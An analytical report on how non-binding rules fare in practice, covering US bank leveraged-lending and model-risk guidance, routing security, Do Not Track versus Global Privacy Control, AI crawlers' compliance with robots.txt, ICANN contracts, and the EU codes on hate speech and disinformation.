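In 2017 Senator Pat Toomey asked GAO whether the guidance was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The act requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and lets Congress overturn it by a fast-track vote. The three regulators had never sent the guidance to Congress. They argued that it was only a statement of how they planned to use their discretion and was not binding.

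GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2017) accepted that the guidance set no binding norm and did not decide the outcome of any examination, but still concluded that it was a rule under the act. The act borrows a very broad definition of a rule, which covers any agency statement of future effect designed to "implement, interpret, or prescribe law or policy". The act's sponsors had told Congress in 1996 that this included policy statements and guideline documents. Congress was therefore entitled to review guidance that did not bind banks, which was awkward because the guidance had already moved a large part of the market.

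The guidance remained in place after GAO's opinion, but regulators became more relaxed about it. Early in 2018 Joseph Otting, then head of the OCC, said publicly that banks could depart from it if they lent safely. By early 2019, the share of large new corporate loans going to borrowers with debt above six times EBITDA had passed its 2007 and 2014 peaks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* of May 2019. One would expect this rise if banks had been responding more to examiners than to the text, which had not changed. But the evidence is inconclusive, because investors were also eager to lend at the time and the figure includes loans from non-banks.

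Republican-led criticism continued anyway. In November 2025, members of the House Financial Services Committee complained in a letter to the regulators that examiners were still enforcing the guidance, according to Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025). If so, examiners had ignored both GAO's opinion and the regulators' own 2021 rules against criticising a bank merely for departing from guidance. The letter is a political document, and the examination records that could confirm its claim are secret.

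The OCC and FDIC withdrew from the guidance and the 2014 answers on 5 December 2025. They called both overly restrictive and noted that the guidance had unintentionally covered some loans to financially strong companies. The agencies replaced them with eight general principles that contain no numbers. Banks should still consider whether a borrower can reduce its debt "over a reasonable period", and examiners will still review the loans. Of the three dimensions in the first section, precision dropped sharply, while the obligation to lend safely did not change. The Federal Reserve had not withdrawn when White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance* described the change, so for a time a large banking group could face the old text from one regulator and the new principles from another.

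### Did total risk fall?

Regulators wrote the guidance to protect the financial system as well as individual banks. A bank complies when it stops making a risky loan, but if a fund then makes the same loan, the borrower is no safer.

Kim, Plosser and Santos did not find that non-banks lent on looser terms than banks, but they did find that non-banks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund the loans they were taking over. Some of the risk that had left the banks was therefore returning as loans to the new lenders, which is the "revolving door" in the paper's title.

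The guidance already covered this route but did not block it. One of the 2014 answers dealt with bank loans to business development companies, which are investment companies that lend to mid-sized firms. If such a company held leveraged loans, the bank had to measure and report its own loan to the company as leveraged.

Banks have since used this route heavily. The Boston Fed's *Study finds large bank lending to private equity, credit funds rising fast* (2025) estimates that large banks' commitments to private equity and private credit funds (funds that lend directly to companies) grew from about $10 billion in 2013 to about $300 billion in 2023. *Bank Lending to Non-Bank Financial Intermediaries* (Leigh, Levin and Talbi, 2026) puts bank lending to all non-bank financial firms, including mortgage lenders, at $1.7 trillion in early 2026. That was 12% of all bank loans, up from less than 1%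 fifteen years earlier.

The guidance can't have caused most of this growth. Capital rules tightened over the same period, and pension funds and insurers wanted higher returns than bonds paid. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) points out that some of the growth is only banks reclassifying existing loans into the category. The timing in the New York study is better evidence of a link than the size of these totals.

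Lending through a fund also changes who loses money first. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of leveraged loans, financed with $60 million from a bank and $40 million from investors. The loans would have to lose 40% of their value before the bank lost anything. If the bank had made the loans itself, it would have lost money on the first default. In this invented example, moving the loans to a non-bank makes the bank much safer and puts the first losses on investors, who can usually bear them better than depositors can. A summer 2026 Boston Fed study, described in *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit* (Volkova, 2026), makes a similar point about business development companies. Banks have been committing more money to these companies but hold senior claims on their assets.

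That protection depends on the loans being worth what the fund reports. Private loans rarely trade, so their value is largely an estimate, and the bank and its examiners know less about the final borrower than if the bank had made the loan itself. In October 2026 the Federal Reserve was asking Morgan Stanley, Barclays and other banks how they valued private credit loans (Dimauro 2026, *Private-credit worries spur Fed review*). A few days earlier, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook had said that private credit did not seem to be adding to risks in the financial system for now, but that regulators needed more information about it (Volkova 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*).

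The guidance probably lowered the risk of losses inside the banks it covered. Whether it lowered risk in the system as a whole is unknown, and it made that risk harder for supervisors to see. Loans moved outside the banks because the guidance covered only banks, and its lack of legal force had little to do with it. A binding statute with the same scope would also have pushed loans out, perhaps more of them, since it would have pushed out loans that examiners had been willing to allow.

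### Guidance on models, from credit scores to AI

Banks rely on models to decide who gets a loan, price investments and spot money laundering. A model can be wrong, or a bank can use a good one for a purpose it doesn't suit. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on both risks, usually called SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's letter. The FDIC adopted it in 2017 for banks with more than $1 billion in assets.

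The guidance defined a model broadly, as any quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions to turn data into estimates. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models and have each one tested before use by people who had not built it. The testers had to check whether the design made sense, monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with what happened. They also needed enough expertise and standing in the bank to get a bad model changed, which the regulators called "effective challenge".

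SR 11-7 was not binding, but examiners treated it as a checklist. They asked to see banks' model inventories and test reports, and recorded gaps as matters that required the board's attention. For most of the 2010s, the Federal Reserve also reviewed the largest banks' capital plans every year, and could stop a bank from raising its dividend if it distrusted the plan. It did so to Citigroup in 2014, partly because Citigroup could not project losses in a crisis well enough for some of its foreign businesses. The Fed's power to do this came from a binding rule on capital plans, but banks could learn from SR 11-7 what the Fed considered good modelling.

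Banks responded to SR 11-7 by building departments to test models. Outside suppliers had to adapt as well, because a bank can't validate a credit score if the seller won't explain how it works. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that service providers, like banks, had come to rely heavily on the guidance. It is much harder to establish how many bad loans or false alarms this prevented, because every large bank came under the guidance at once and the test reports are confidential. The evidence on SR 11-7 is therefore much weaker than the evidence on leveraged lending.

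The 2011 guidance applied to machine learning without being rewritten. A neural network that predicts whether a borrower will default turns data into an estimate, so it fits the guidance's definition of a model, which was written before banks used such systems widely. When the regulators asked the public in 2021 how banks were using AI, they listed the guidance among the documents that already applied. Banks then had to work out how to check the design of a model whose workings nobody can understand by reading an equation. Most used statistical explanations of individual predictions and compared the model with simpler ones. The flexibility that makes soft law vague was useful here, because a 2011 regulation listing approved statistical tests would have become obsolete or an obstacle.

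The guidance also had drawbacks. Banks complained that full testing slowed down changes to their anti-money-laundering software, and in 2021 the regulators issued a separate statement to remind them that the principles were flexible and not binding. Since this reminder was needed ten years later, the regulators had probably not been treating the guidance as optional when they enforced it.

On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is aimed at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, which excludes the great majority of American banks. The regulators also rescinded the 2021 statement on money laundering and a 1997 OCC bulletin on credit scoring. The new guidance keeps the principle that effort should match the risk of the model, and gives it more emphasis.

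The largest change in the revised guidance is that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", according to the FDIC's release, quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). Regulators took almost the opposite approach in November 2014, when they got banks to act on the leveraged lending guidance by spelling out that examiners would criticise those that did not. If guidance worked because of that threat, banks should now start to drop the parts of SR 11-7 that cost more than they are worth to the bank. They will probably keep testing models that could lose them serious money, because shareholders would want it anyway. They are more likely to cut documentation for minor models. Examiners can also still act against unsafe practices under the statute, so the new wording would do little to protect a bank whose untested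 model causes large losses.

Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* explains that the revised guidance does not apply to generative AI, such as chatbots, or to AI agents that carry out tasks by themselves. The guidance still covers older kinds of machine learning. A large bank that scores loan applicants with a neural network can therefore look up what its regulators consider good testing, but a bank that lets an AI agent handle customers' disputes has to work this out from general principles of safe banking.

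## Why do some voluntary internet standards spread while others are ignored?

Examiners can press a bank to follow guidance because they read its files and grade its managers. Nobody supervises compliance with the internet's technical standards this way. Almost every connected device still follows some of them exactly, while companies openly ignore others.

Anyone may join the IETF's mailing lists and meetings. The chair of a working group judges, without a vote, whether the group has reached rough consensus, which means that it has dealt with the serious objections even if some people still disagree. The ISP Column (2021) traces the IETF's motto, "rough consensus and running code", to a 1992 talk by Dave Clark of MIT. "Running code" means that engineers prefer designs that already work in real software.

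IETF standards often use the word MUST, but compliance is voluntary. Nottingham, who has long worked on web standards, says "There are no standards police" is a stock reply among IETF participants to newcomers who expect enforcement.

Many of these standards don't need enforcement because products that ignore them are incompatible with everything else. For example, a phone that sent its messages in a different format couldn't load a web page. In the earlier inequality, M is then nearly the whole value of the product, and C is small because working software is free.

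In the 1980s many governments backed OSI, a set of protocols that competed with the internet protocols, and from August 1990 the US government required federal agencies to buy network equipment that supported it. Agencies mostly kept using the internet protocols anyway, because the people they wanted to reach used them, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995.

A voluntary internet standard enforces itself only where the machine at the other end can detect a departure from it and the connection then fails. A server can immediately detect a message in the wrong format, but not what a company does with the data afterwards. A network that skips a security check also escapes enforcement, because it stays connected to everyone.

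### Routing security

The internet consists of tens of thousands of networks run by phone companies, cloud providers, universities and others. Each announces to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can deliver traffic to, and the neighbours pass the announcement on. The protocol they use, the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), has no built-in way to check whether an announcement is true. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing some of YouTube's addresses as its own. The announcement leaked abroad, and YouTube went offline for much of the world for about two hours.

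The remedy has two parts. First, whoever holds a block of addresses publishes a signed record, called a route origin authorisation, that names the network allowed to announce it. Second, other networks perform route origin validation: they download these records, compare incoming announcements with them, and discard any that conflict. If a university's record names network 100 and network 200 announces the university's addresses, networks that validate will ignore the announcement, while others may send the university's traffic to network 200.

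*The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) counts 50 documents that specify the system's core components. Publishing a record takes little work and protects the publisher's own addresses. Validation protects a network's customers from being misdirected, but much of the benefit goes to the address holders. It also requires extra software, and a mistake in someone else's record can cut customers off from a legitimate site. One would therefore expect more networks to publish records than to validate.

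The figures fit that expectation. *pqRPKI* (2026) counted 319,186 authorisations in August 2025. *Pruning the Tree* (2025) found 4,211 working copies of the validation software in April 2025, and projected that full deployment would double the average size of the published data and require five times as many copies. Those projections imply that about half of the eligible routes had authorisations, but only about a fifth of networks validated them.

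The estimate for validation is rough. *RPKI-Based Location-Unaware Tor Guard Relay Selection Algorithms* (2025) notes that researchers have no standard way to measure it. One project, RoVista, scores each network by how many false announcements it filters out. A small network can score well on such a test because its provider does the filtering, so counting the networks that run validation software understates how much traffic is safe.

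*Learning to Identify Conflicts in RPKI* (2025) describes progress as slow and identifies a vicious circle. A network that validates can still lose traffic if a network further along the path doesn't, so early adopters carry the full burden and get only part of the benefit.

Large networks did the most to break this circle. AT&T began discarding conflicting announcements from other networks in February 2019, and several of the biggest international carriers followed over the next two years. When a carrier that large validates, false announcements reach far fewer places, so everyone else gains more from publishing a record. In 2020 Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, launched a public page where people could test whether their internet provider validated. Amazon requires customers who bring their own addresses to its cloud to publish a record first.

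The industry also has a pledge, Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security (MANRS), dating from 2014. An independent 2022 study by Du and colleagues found that participants were more likely than other networks to follow the pledge's practices, although some fell short. Careful networks are more likely to sign, so this is weak evidence of the pledge's effect. The basic commitment covers only a network's own announcements and those of its customers, which is less than full validation.

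Governments got involved later. The Netherlands put the standard on its "comply or explain" list for public bodies and set the end of 2024 as a target. In June 2024 the US Federal Communications Commission proposed that the nine largest American broadband providers file routing security plans. Published records already covered about half of all routes by then, so the proposal can't have caused that growth. Nobody has clearly separated the effects of the other influences, but the carriers' decisions came early and changed the incentives of everyone connected to them.

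### Do Not Track

Validation requires some effort from a network. A website that honours requests not to track people loses income, because advertisers pay more to reach people whose habits they know.

Researchers proposed Do Not Track in 2009. A browser with the setting switched on adds the line "DNT: 1" to every request it sends. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on web tracking, every major browser adopted the signal, but no law ever made it binding.

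For a while it seemed that Do Not Track, a browser setting that asks websites not to track the user, might not need legal backing. The FTC endorsed the idea in 2010, and in February 2012 the main advertising trade groups promised at a White House event to honour the setting. But they never agreed with privacy groups on what honouring it meant. Privacy groups wanted companies to stop collecting data about people's browsing, whereas advertisers were mostly offering to stop using that data to target ads.

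Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Advertisers objected that a default didn't express anyone's choice and said they would disregard it. They had a point, but the default also made the promise to honour the signal far more expensive, because honouring it for half of all visitors costs much more than honouring it for 5%.

The advertising groups left the negotiations over the Do Not Track browser setting in 2013, and the web's standards body closed its working group in January 2019. Apple removed the setting from Safari that year, and Mozilla removed it from Firefox in 2025. In *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals*, Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) showed California's privacy regulator that Chrome still had the setting in July 2026.

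California's Do Not Track law only required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal. A site could comply by saying in its privacy policy that it didn't respond. This was a weak form of "comply or explain", since the site didn't have to give a reason and hardly anyone read the disclosure.

### The same kind of signal with a law behind it

Global Privacy Control (GPC) works almost identically to Do Not Track, with the browser adding the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to its requests. According to *Technical Report* (2025), Ashkan Soltani and Sebastian Zimmeck proposed it with Mozilla, the New York Times and others. But the California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents a right to stop businesses selling their data or sharing it for targeted advertising, and its regulations require businesses to "treat the opt-out preference signal as a valid request". By November 2025, four states required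 businesses to respect GPC.

In February 2021, just after California's attorney general publicly backed the signal, fewer than ten websites had adopted it. In a study from August 2022, 12% of the sites tested honoured it.

Hausladen, Wang and colleagues (2025) made the most careful measurement in *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time*. Their software visited 11,708 sites from a Los Angeles internet address, sent the signal, reloaded each page and checked whether the site had changed the codes it uses to tell advertising partners about a visitor's choice. They counted only sites that appeared to sell or share data and used at least one such code. Of these, 44% fully opted the visitor out in December 2023, 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April 2024.

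The true rate could be higher or lower. Nearly two-thirds of the sites that seemed to sell data used none of the codes. If all of those sites had ignored the signal, the April figure would fall to 17%. But many were probably too small for the law to cover, and some may have complied in ways the software couldn't detect. A correct code also doesn't prove that the partners who received it stopped using the data.

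Some sites failed to honor the GPC signal by accident. Hausladen and colleagues told Raptive, which manages advertising for many publishers, that its sites didn't respond to the signal when they first loaded. Raptive found that its code ran too late and fixed it. That fix alone would have raised the opt-out rate for the newest type of code from 15% to 36%. Christo Wilson of Northeastern University told the California regulator that such timing problems are common, because a page may load its advertising trackers before its consent software. GPC can avoid the problem because the signal arrives with the first request.

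*Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) reports less favourable results. Only 814 of the 25,000 most popular sites honoured Global Privacy Control in November 2023. That is about 3% of the total, but 27% of the 2,987 sites that offered any way to opt out. The law also doesn't apply to every site on the list.

The problem persisted in a later audit, for which the firm webXray visited more than 7,000 popular sites from California in March 2026 with GPC switched on. 404 Media's *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out* reports that 55% of the sites still set advertising cookies. According to The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at ‘industrial scale,’ survey finds* (2026), Google's trackers set cookies in 86% of cases despite the signal, Meta's in 69% and Microsoft's in 50%.

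Google replied that webXray had misunderstood its products, and Microsoft said it needs some cookies for operational purposes. The objection has some merit, because the law restricts selling and sharing data, and a cookie alone doesn't prove either occurred. But operational needs may not explain the large number of cookies Microsoft set.

### What the law added

Comparing GPC with Do Not Track is close to a controlled test of legal force, since the two signals look alike and many of the same companies receive them. The comparison is imperfect because GPC is a narrower request and arrived when many sites already had consent software that could respond to it. But those sites had bought the software largely because of privacy laws, so this advantage is probably partly due to the law too. A 2025 study by Rasaii and colleagues, which Zimmeck and colleagues cite, found that switching on GPC cut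 one persistent kind of tracking cookie by 30% on average.

The law therefore seems to have turned a signal that almost everyone ignored into one that about half of sites honour. Weak enforcement probably explains much of the shortfall. The examples of GPC cases that Zimmeck and colleagues list include none between August 2022 and July 2025, so companies had seen very little enforcement when Hausladen and colleagues made their measurements. Enforcement has picked up since then. The table shows cases that involved the signal, though most of the penalties also covered other violations.

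| Date | Company | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sephora | $1.2 million |
| July 2025 | Healthline | $1.55 million |
| September 2025 | Tractor Supply | $1.35 million |
| February 2026 | Disney | $2.75 million |
| March 2026 | PlayOn Sports | $1.1 million |
| November 2026 | FedEx | $2.975 million |
| November 2026 | Polaris | $910,986 |
| November 2026 | Hertz | $1.55 million |

Most of these companies had heard of the rule. Disney applied the signal only to the device that sent it, even when the viewer was logged in to an account, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Privacy Updates Q1 2026* (2026). *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026), from the state privacy agency CalPrivacy, says that FedEx also falsely claimed not to sell or share personal data. De La Torre's *CalPrivacy’s Polaris Enforcement* (2026) reports that investigators saw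 Polaris's "Decline All" button set off a Meta tracker.

The eight penalties total about $13.4 million, far less than the €421 million in cookie fines that France's regulator imposed from 2020 to 2022. A large advertiser could treat the eight penalties as a cost of business. An order against the clothing retailer Filson may worry companies more. CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) reports that Filson must stop selling or sharing device data with advertising companies until it can certify that it complies with detailed obligations.

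California is adding to the legal requirements behind opt-out signals. From January 2027, browsers operating in the state must offer one, which will raise the number of people who send it and therefore the cost of honouring it. On 4 December 2026, CalPrivacy (2026) also proposed rules that would recognise Global Privacy Control (GPC) by name and require businesses to act on an opt-out signal before they load trackers used to sell or share data. Do Not Track failed when Microsoft tried to make it the default. Advertisers can't respond to the same step with GPC by leaving the talks, because it is backed by law.

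### Which crawlers obey robots.txt?

A crawler is a program that automatically visits and copies web pages for a search engine or, more recently, for training an AI model. Since 1994 website owners have used a text file, robots.txt, to list the pages that crawlers should avoid. The IETF made it a formal standard in 2022, but the file doesn't block anything, so a crawler can still copy the listed pages whether or not it has read the file.

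Search engines had good reason to respect robots.txt because they needed websites' cooperation, and they sent websites visitors in return. AI companies offer websites less in return. *terms.txt* (2026) cites a Pew study of 900 American adults, who clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI summary and in 15% when it didn't. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference.

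Website owners have responded with more restrictions. In April 2023, they restricted AI crawlers' access to almost none of the text in widely used AI training datasets. A year later, they restricted access to more than 5% of that text, and to more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt files. They used one busy website at Duke University and changed its file every two weeks, starting with the university's normal version. The second version set a 30-second delay between pages, the third allowed most crawlers to read only one folder, and the last disallowed most of them entirely. The researchers could compare each crawler with its own earlier behaviour, so they could measure whether the rules changed what it did as well as whether it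 complied.

Averaged across crawler types, compliance fell as the rules got stricter, from 62% for the delay to 31% for the single folder and 26% for the total ban. The table gives results for seven AI crawlers. For the total ban, 100% means the crawler requested nothing except robots.txt.

| Crawler | Promises to obey? | Single folder | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 100% | 100% |
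| Amazonbot (Amazon) | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | Yes | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | No | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 0% | 3% |

Crawlers whose operators had publicly promised to obey robots.txt were more likely to comply with it. Kim and colleagues list 28 crawlers of all kinds, 18 of which are covered by such a promise. Under the total ban, 11 of those 18 complied at least 92% of the time, while none of the ten without a promise complied more than 38% of the time. But seven of the 18 broke their promise, including Applebot, which was among the busiest visitors to the university's sites.

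Some of the apparent violations may have innocent explanations. Fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file again within a week, so some may have been using an old version. Anyone can also label a program "GPTBot", so an impostor's visits may be counted against OpenAI. The results come from one university site in early 2025, and companies may have changed their crawlers since.

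A more serious limitation is that the named crawlers are only those whose operators chose to identify them, which makes robots.txt look more effective than it is. Automated browsers that hid who ran them complied with the total ban about 1% of the time. A company that intends to ignore the file has good reason to hide its crawlers' identity too, just as the firm with the most to lose from a voluntary code stays out of it.

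Many site owners would let a company index their pages for search but not train a model on them. Robots.txt doesn't support this distinction because it only allows or forbids access to a page. According to *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), Cloudflare has created an extra line for the file that states separate preferences for search, AI answers and AI training, and has said it will add the line to the files it manages for customers. The IETF set up a working group in 2025 to agree on a common vocabulary for such preferences.

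A clearer vocabulary would remove the excuse that a company didn't understand what a site owner wanted, but the company would still have an incentive to take the text. To change that incentive, site owners need technical blocks or legal backing, such as the EU's AI code, whose copyright chapter commits signatories to follow robots.txt.

### Domain names and contracts

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private nonprofit in California, coordinates the domain name system. *Soft Law in U.S. ICT Sectors* (Thierer, 2020) uses domain name management as a case study of soft law. But companies can't ignore ICANN's rules as they ignored Do Not Track, because the rules are in contracts they have signed.

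The company that runs .com has a contract with ICANN, and so do the registrars that sell .com names to the public. A registrar that breaks its contract can lose its accreditation and with it the business. Registrars must also require anyone who registers a .com name to accept a procedure in which a panel can order the name transferred to a trademark owner. The rules may come from discussions among companies, governments and campaigners, but a court can enforce the contracts, so in practice the rules work much more like hard law.

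ICANN has this power because a .com name is useless unless the rest of the domain name system recognises it. Most operators of country endings, such as Germany's .de, have not signed the same kind of contract, and ICANN's dispute procedure doesn't bind them. Website owners have even less power over crawlers, which can copy a public page without agreeing to anything.

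## Did online platforms keep the European codes on hate speech and disinformation?

The big social media companies signed two European codes, one on hate speech in 2016 and one on disinformation in 2018. No court could enforce either code, whereas ICANN can enforce its rules because registrars have signed contracts with it. Outside groups tested whether companies followed the hate speech code, but the companies reported on their own performance under the disinformation code.

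The codes also differ in legal backing. EU countries must treat public incitement to racial or religious hatred as a crime, and a platform that knowingly leaves illegal posts online can become liable for them, but most disinformation is legal. If companies kept one code better than the other, the difference in monitoring or in law could explain it, and two codes are too few to tell which.

### Six weeks of test reports

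Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed on the three-page hate speech code with the European Commission in May 2016, and eight more services joined by 2022. The companies promised to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and to remove any content that was illegal.

*The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech* (Michalon, 2025) describes how the Commission checked compliance with the hate speech code. For about six weeks in most years, civil society groups looked for posts they believed broke national hate speech laws and reported them as ordinary users would. If a platform ignored a report, the group could try again through a channel reserved for "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports the platform had agreed to take more seriously. The groups recorded what happened, and the Commission published the totals. Twelve organisations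 took part in the first round and 36 in the seventh, when they sent 3,634 reports.

The table gives rounded averages for all the companies tested, along with the removal rates of three founding signatories from the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022).

| Results published | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed | Facebook removed | YouTube removed | Twitter removed |
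|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% | 28% | 49% | 19% |
| June 2017 | 51% | 59% | 67% | 66% | 37% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% | 80% | 75% | 46% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% | 82% | 85% | 44% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% | 88% | 80% | 36% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% | 70% | 59% | 50% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% | 69% | 90% | 45% |

In 2019 the Commission said the results confirmed that "self-regulation works". But the threat of legislation probably caused some of the rise in removals. Most of that rise came between the first two rounds, when the German government proposed a law with fines of up to €50 million for platforms that failed to delete illegal posts quickly. Germany passed the law in June 2017.

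The later fall has no firm explanation. One coalition of civil society groups thought the pandemic had distracted companies. The dates fit, since the tests behind the 2020 results took place in late 2019, before the pandemic. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter came too late to explain the fall, five months after the last round of tests.

The code asked companies to review only a majority of reports within 24 hours, so every company whose results the Commission reported in 2022 still met the target, even though the average share reviewed in that time had fallen by 26 percentage points in two years. Twitter reviewed 54% of reports within 24 hours and Instagram 57%.

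### What the removal rates miss

The Commission told companies roughly when the tests would happen, and several groups thought the platforms could spot the sudden wave of reports anyway. One participant told Michalon in 2019 that "no one takes sick leave or goes on holidays" in the relevant departments during a test. A Commission official accepted that companies probably knew the timing but doubted that it changed what they did.

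To check this, the groups ran their own tests at other times, with EU money. One coalition did so in 2019 and 2020 and also published the data its members had collected during two official rounds. Michalon compared the two sets and found that, with few exceptions, platforms removed a larger share of posts within 24 hours during the official rounds. A larger project ran continuously through 2023 and 2024, with between 1,700 and 7,200 cases per platform, and found that most companies fell well short of their commitments. These groups campaign against hate speech and may want to show that platforms are failing. But they also collected the data for the official rounds, so their bias can't easily explain why the results differed.

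The results also depend on which posts people reported. The Commission never claimed that the sample was representative, and the mix of groups and countries changed from round to round. YouTube's jump from 59% to 90% in a single year may be due as much to what people reported as to anything YouTube did.

The averages also overstate how well platforms responded to ordinary users. In 2022, the removal rate was 25 percentage points higher for posts reported through the trusted channels than for posts reported by general users. A lower rate would have been expected, because groups often saved those channels for posts that a platform had already declined to remove.

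A platform did not necessarily break the code by leaving a reported post online, because the post may have been legal. In 2022, Facebook disagreed with the groups' assessment of 15.5% of the posts they reported to it. If Facebook was right about all of those posts and left them online, it removed about 82% of the reported posts that were illegal, compared with the published figure of 69% of all reported posts.

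The test could not show whether companies also deleted lawful speech. Groups reported only posts they considered illegal, so a company that deleted everything anyone complained about would have scored 100%. The test also had no comparison group of platforms outside the code and no measurement from before the code began. The figures are therefore decent evidence that companies followed the code during the tests, but weak evidence that the code changed anything.

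Free-expression groups objected to the code from the start. Two digital rights organisations, EDRi and Access Now, walked out of the Commission's discussions with the industry in 2016 because the Commission had negotiated the code without them. The legal scholar Aleksandra Kuczerawy asked in 2017 whether the code was "state interference by proxy". Unlike a publisher that a government orders to delete something, a person whose post a platform deletes after a complaint has no order to challenge in court, even if the Commission's scoring gave the platform a reason to delete it.

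In a reply reproduced by EUbusiness, the Commission says the code covers only illegal hate speech and gives governments no right to take anything down. This describes the text correctly but doesn't address the incentive for platforms to remove lawful posts. Platforms check complaints against their own rules first, those rules ban more than the law does, and the Commission counted removals without counting wrongful ones.

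### Companies marking their own work

Under the 2018 disinformation code, each company chose the commitments it considered relevant and described how it was meeting them. The European Commission's own assessment in 2020 found that companies applied the code unevenly across countries and that the code lacked common measures of success. The European Court of Auditors, which examines EU spending and policy, concluded in 2021 that the code had not made platforms accountable.

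The 2022 revision was meant to fix this with 44 commitments, 128 more specific measures and a list of numbers that companies had to supply. For example, platforms had to report how many researchers had applied for data access and how many they had turned down.

*But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) examined the first reports under the new version of the disinformation code, which Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter published in early 2023. In a separate review for the Irish hub of the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded research network, Mündges and Park found that 55% of the answers to descriptive questions were missing or incomplete. For questions that asked for numbers, the figure was 64%, The Journal reported. They rated only the section on political advertising as adequate.

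A company that leaves out an answer breaks the code, because reporting is one of its commitments. It may still have acted on the others, but outsiders can't check.

Later reviews were at least as critical. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN) found in January 2024 that most big platforms were far from meeting their commitments, and that some misdescribed their policies to look compliant. EFCSN (2024) called this "reneging". Many fact-checkers depend on money from platforms, so they have a stake in the commitments they were assessing. EDMO, which has less of a stake, reached a similar view of the reports for the first half of 2024, finding a "clear gap" between the commitments and the verifiable evidence, according to Euronews (2025).

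Twitter submitted only one report under the revised disinformation code, and the Commission criticised it for containing too little data. The company, soon to be renamed X, left the code in May 2023. The code had no penalty for leaving. That September, a study by the firm TrustLab found that disinformation on X attracted more engagement, relative to other posts, than on any other platform it examined. TrustLab had no comparable figures from before the withdrawal, so the study can't show whether leaving made the problem worse.

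X stayed in the hate speech code. Leaving that code would have gained the company little, because the law would still have required it to deal with illegal posts.

### Under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" they create, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for a breach (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission and national regulators recognised the hate speech code under the DSA in January 2025, and their recognition of the disinformation code took effect on 1 July.

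Signing a code remains voluntary. The Digital Services Act (DSA) lists following a code among the ways to reduce risk, so a signatory gets a recognised benchmark and some evidence that it is complying with the Act. But according to its preamble, taking part in a code does not by itself create a presumption of compliance.

Under the preamble, if a large platform turns down the Commission's invitation to take part without properly explaining why, the Commission may also count this against it when deciding whether it has broken the DSA. This is a weaker form of "comply or explain". In *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*, Democracy Reporting International interprets the provision to mean that a company outside a code must show that its own measures work at least as well. The Commission might use the provision that way in practice, but the wording doesn't go that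 far, and a preamble cannot create a duty on its own.

The one firm obligation signatories take on is a yearly independent audit of whether large platforms keep the commitments they signed. If the finding is negative, the company has a month to respond to the auditor's recommendations.

### Fewer promises

In January 2025, before the audits could begin, the platforms submitted new lists of the disinformation measures they accepted. Democracy Reporting International, a signatory of the code, compared them with the 2022 lists. The average number of measures per service had fallen by 31%, from 77 to 53. Commitments on fact-checking fell by 64%, on political advertising by 55% and on helping researchers by 52%, while commitments to attend the code's permanent task force fell by only 5%.

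| Service | Measures accepted in 2022 | Measures accepted in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bing | 75 | 33 |
| LinkedIn | 99 | 47 |
| TikTok | 114 | 72 |
| YouTube | 77 | 58 |
| Google Search | 70 | 55 |
| Facebook | 112 | 96 |

The platforms had reasonable grounds for dropping some commitments. Google, Microsoft and TikTok dropped the political advertising measures because they ban such adverts, although a ban also needs enforcing, and political actors had got around TikTok's during the Romanian elections. All the platforms dropped a promise to fund an independent body to vet researchers, but the Digital Services Act now gives vetted researchers a legal route to data.

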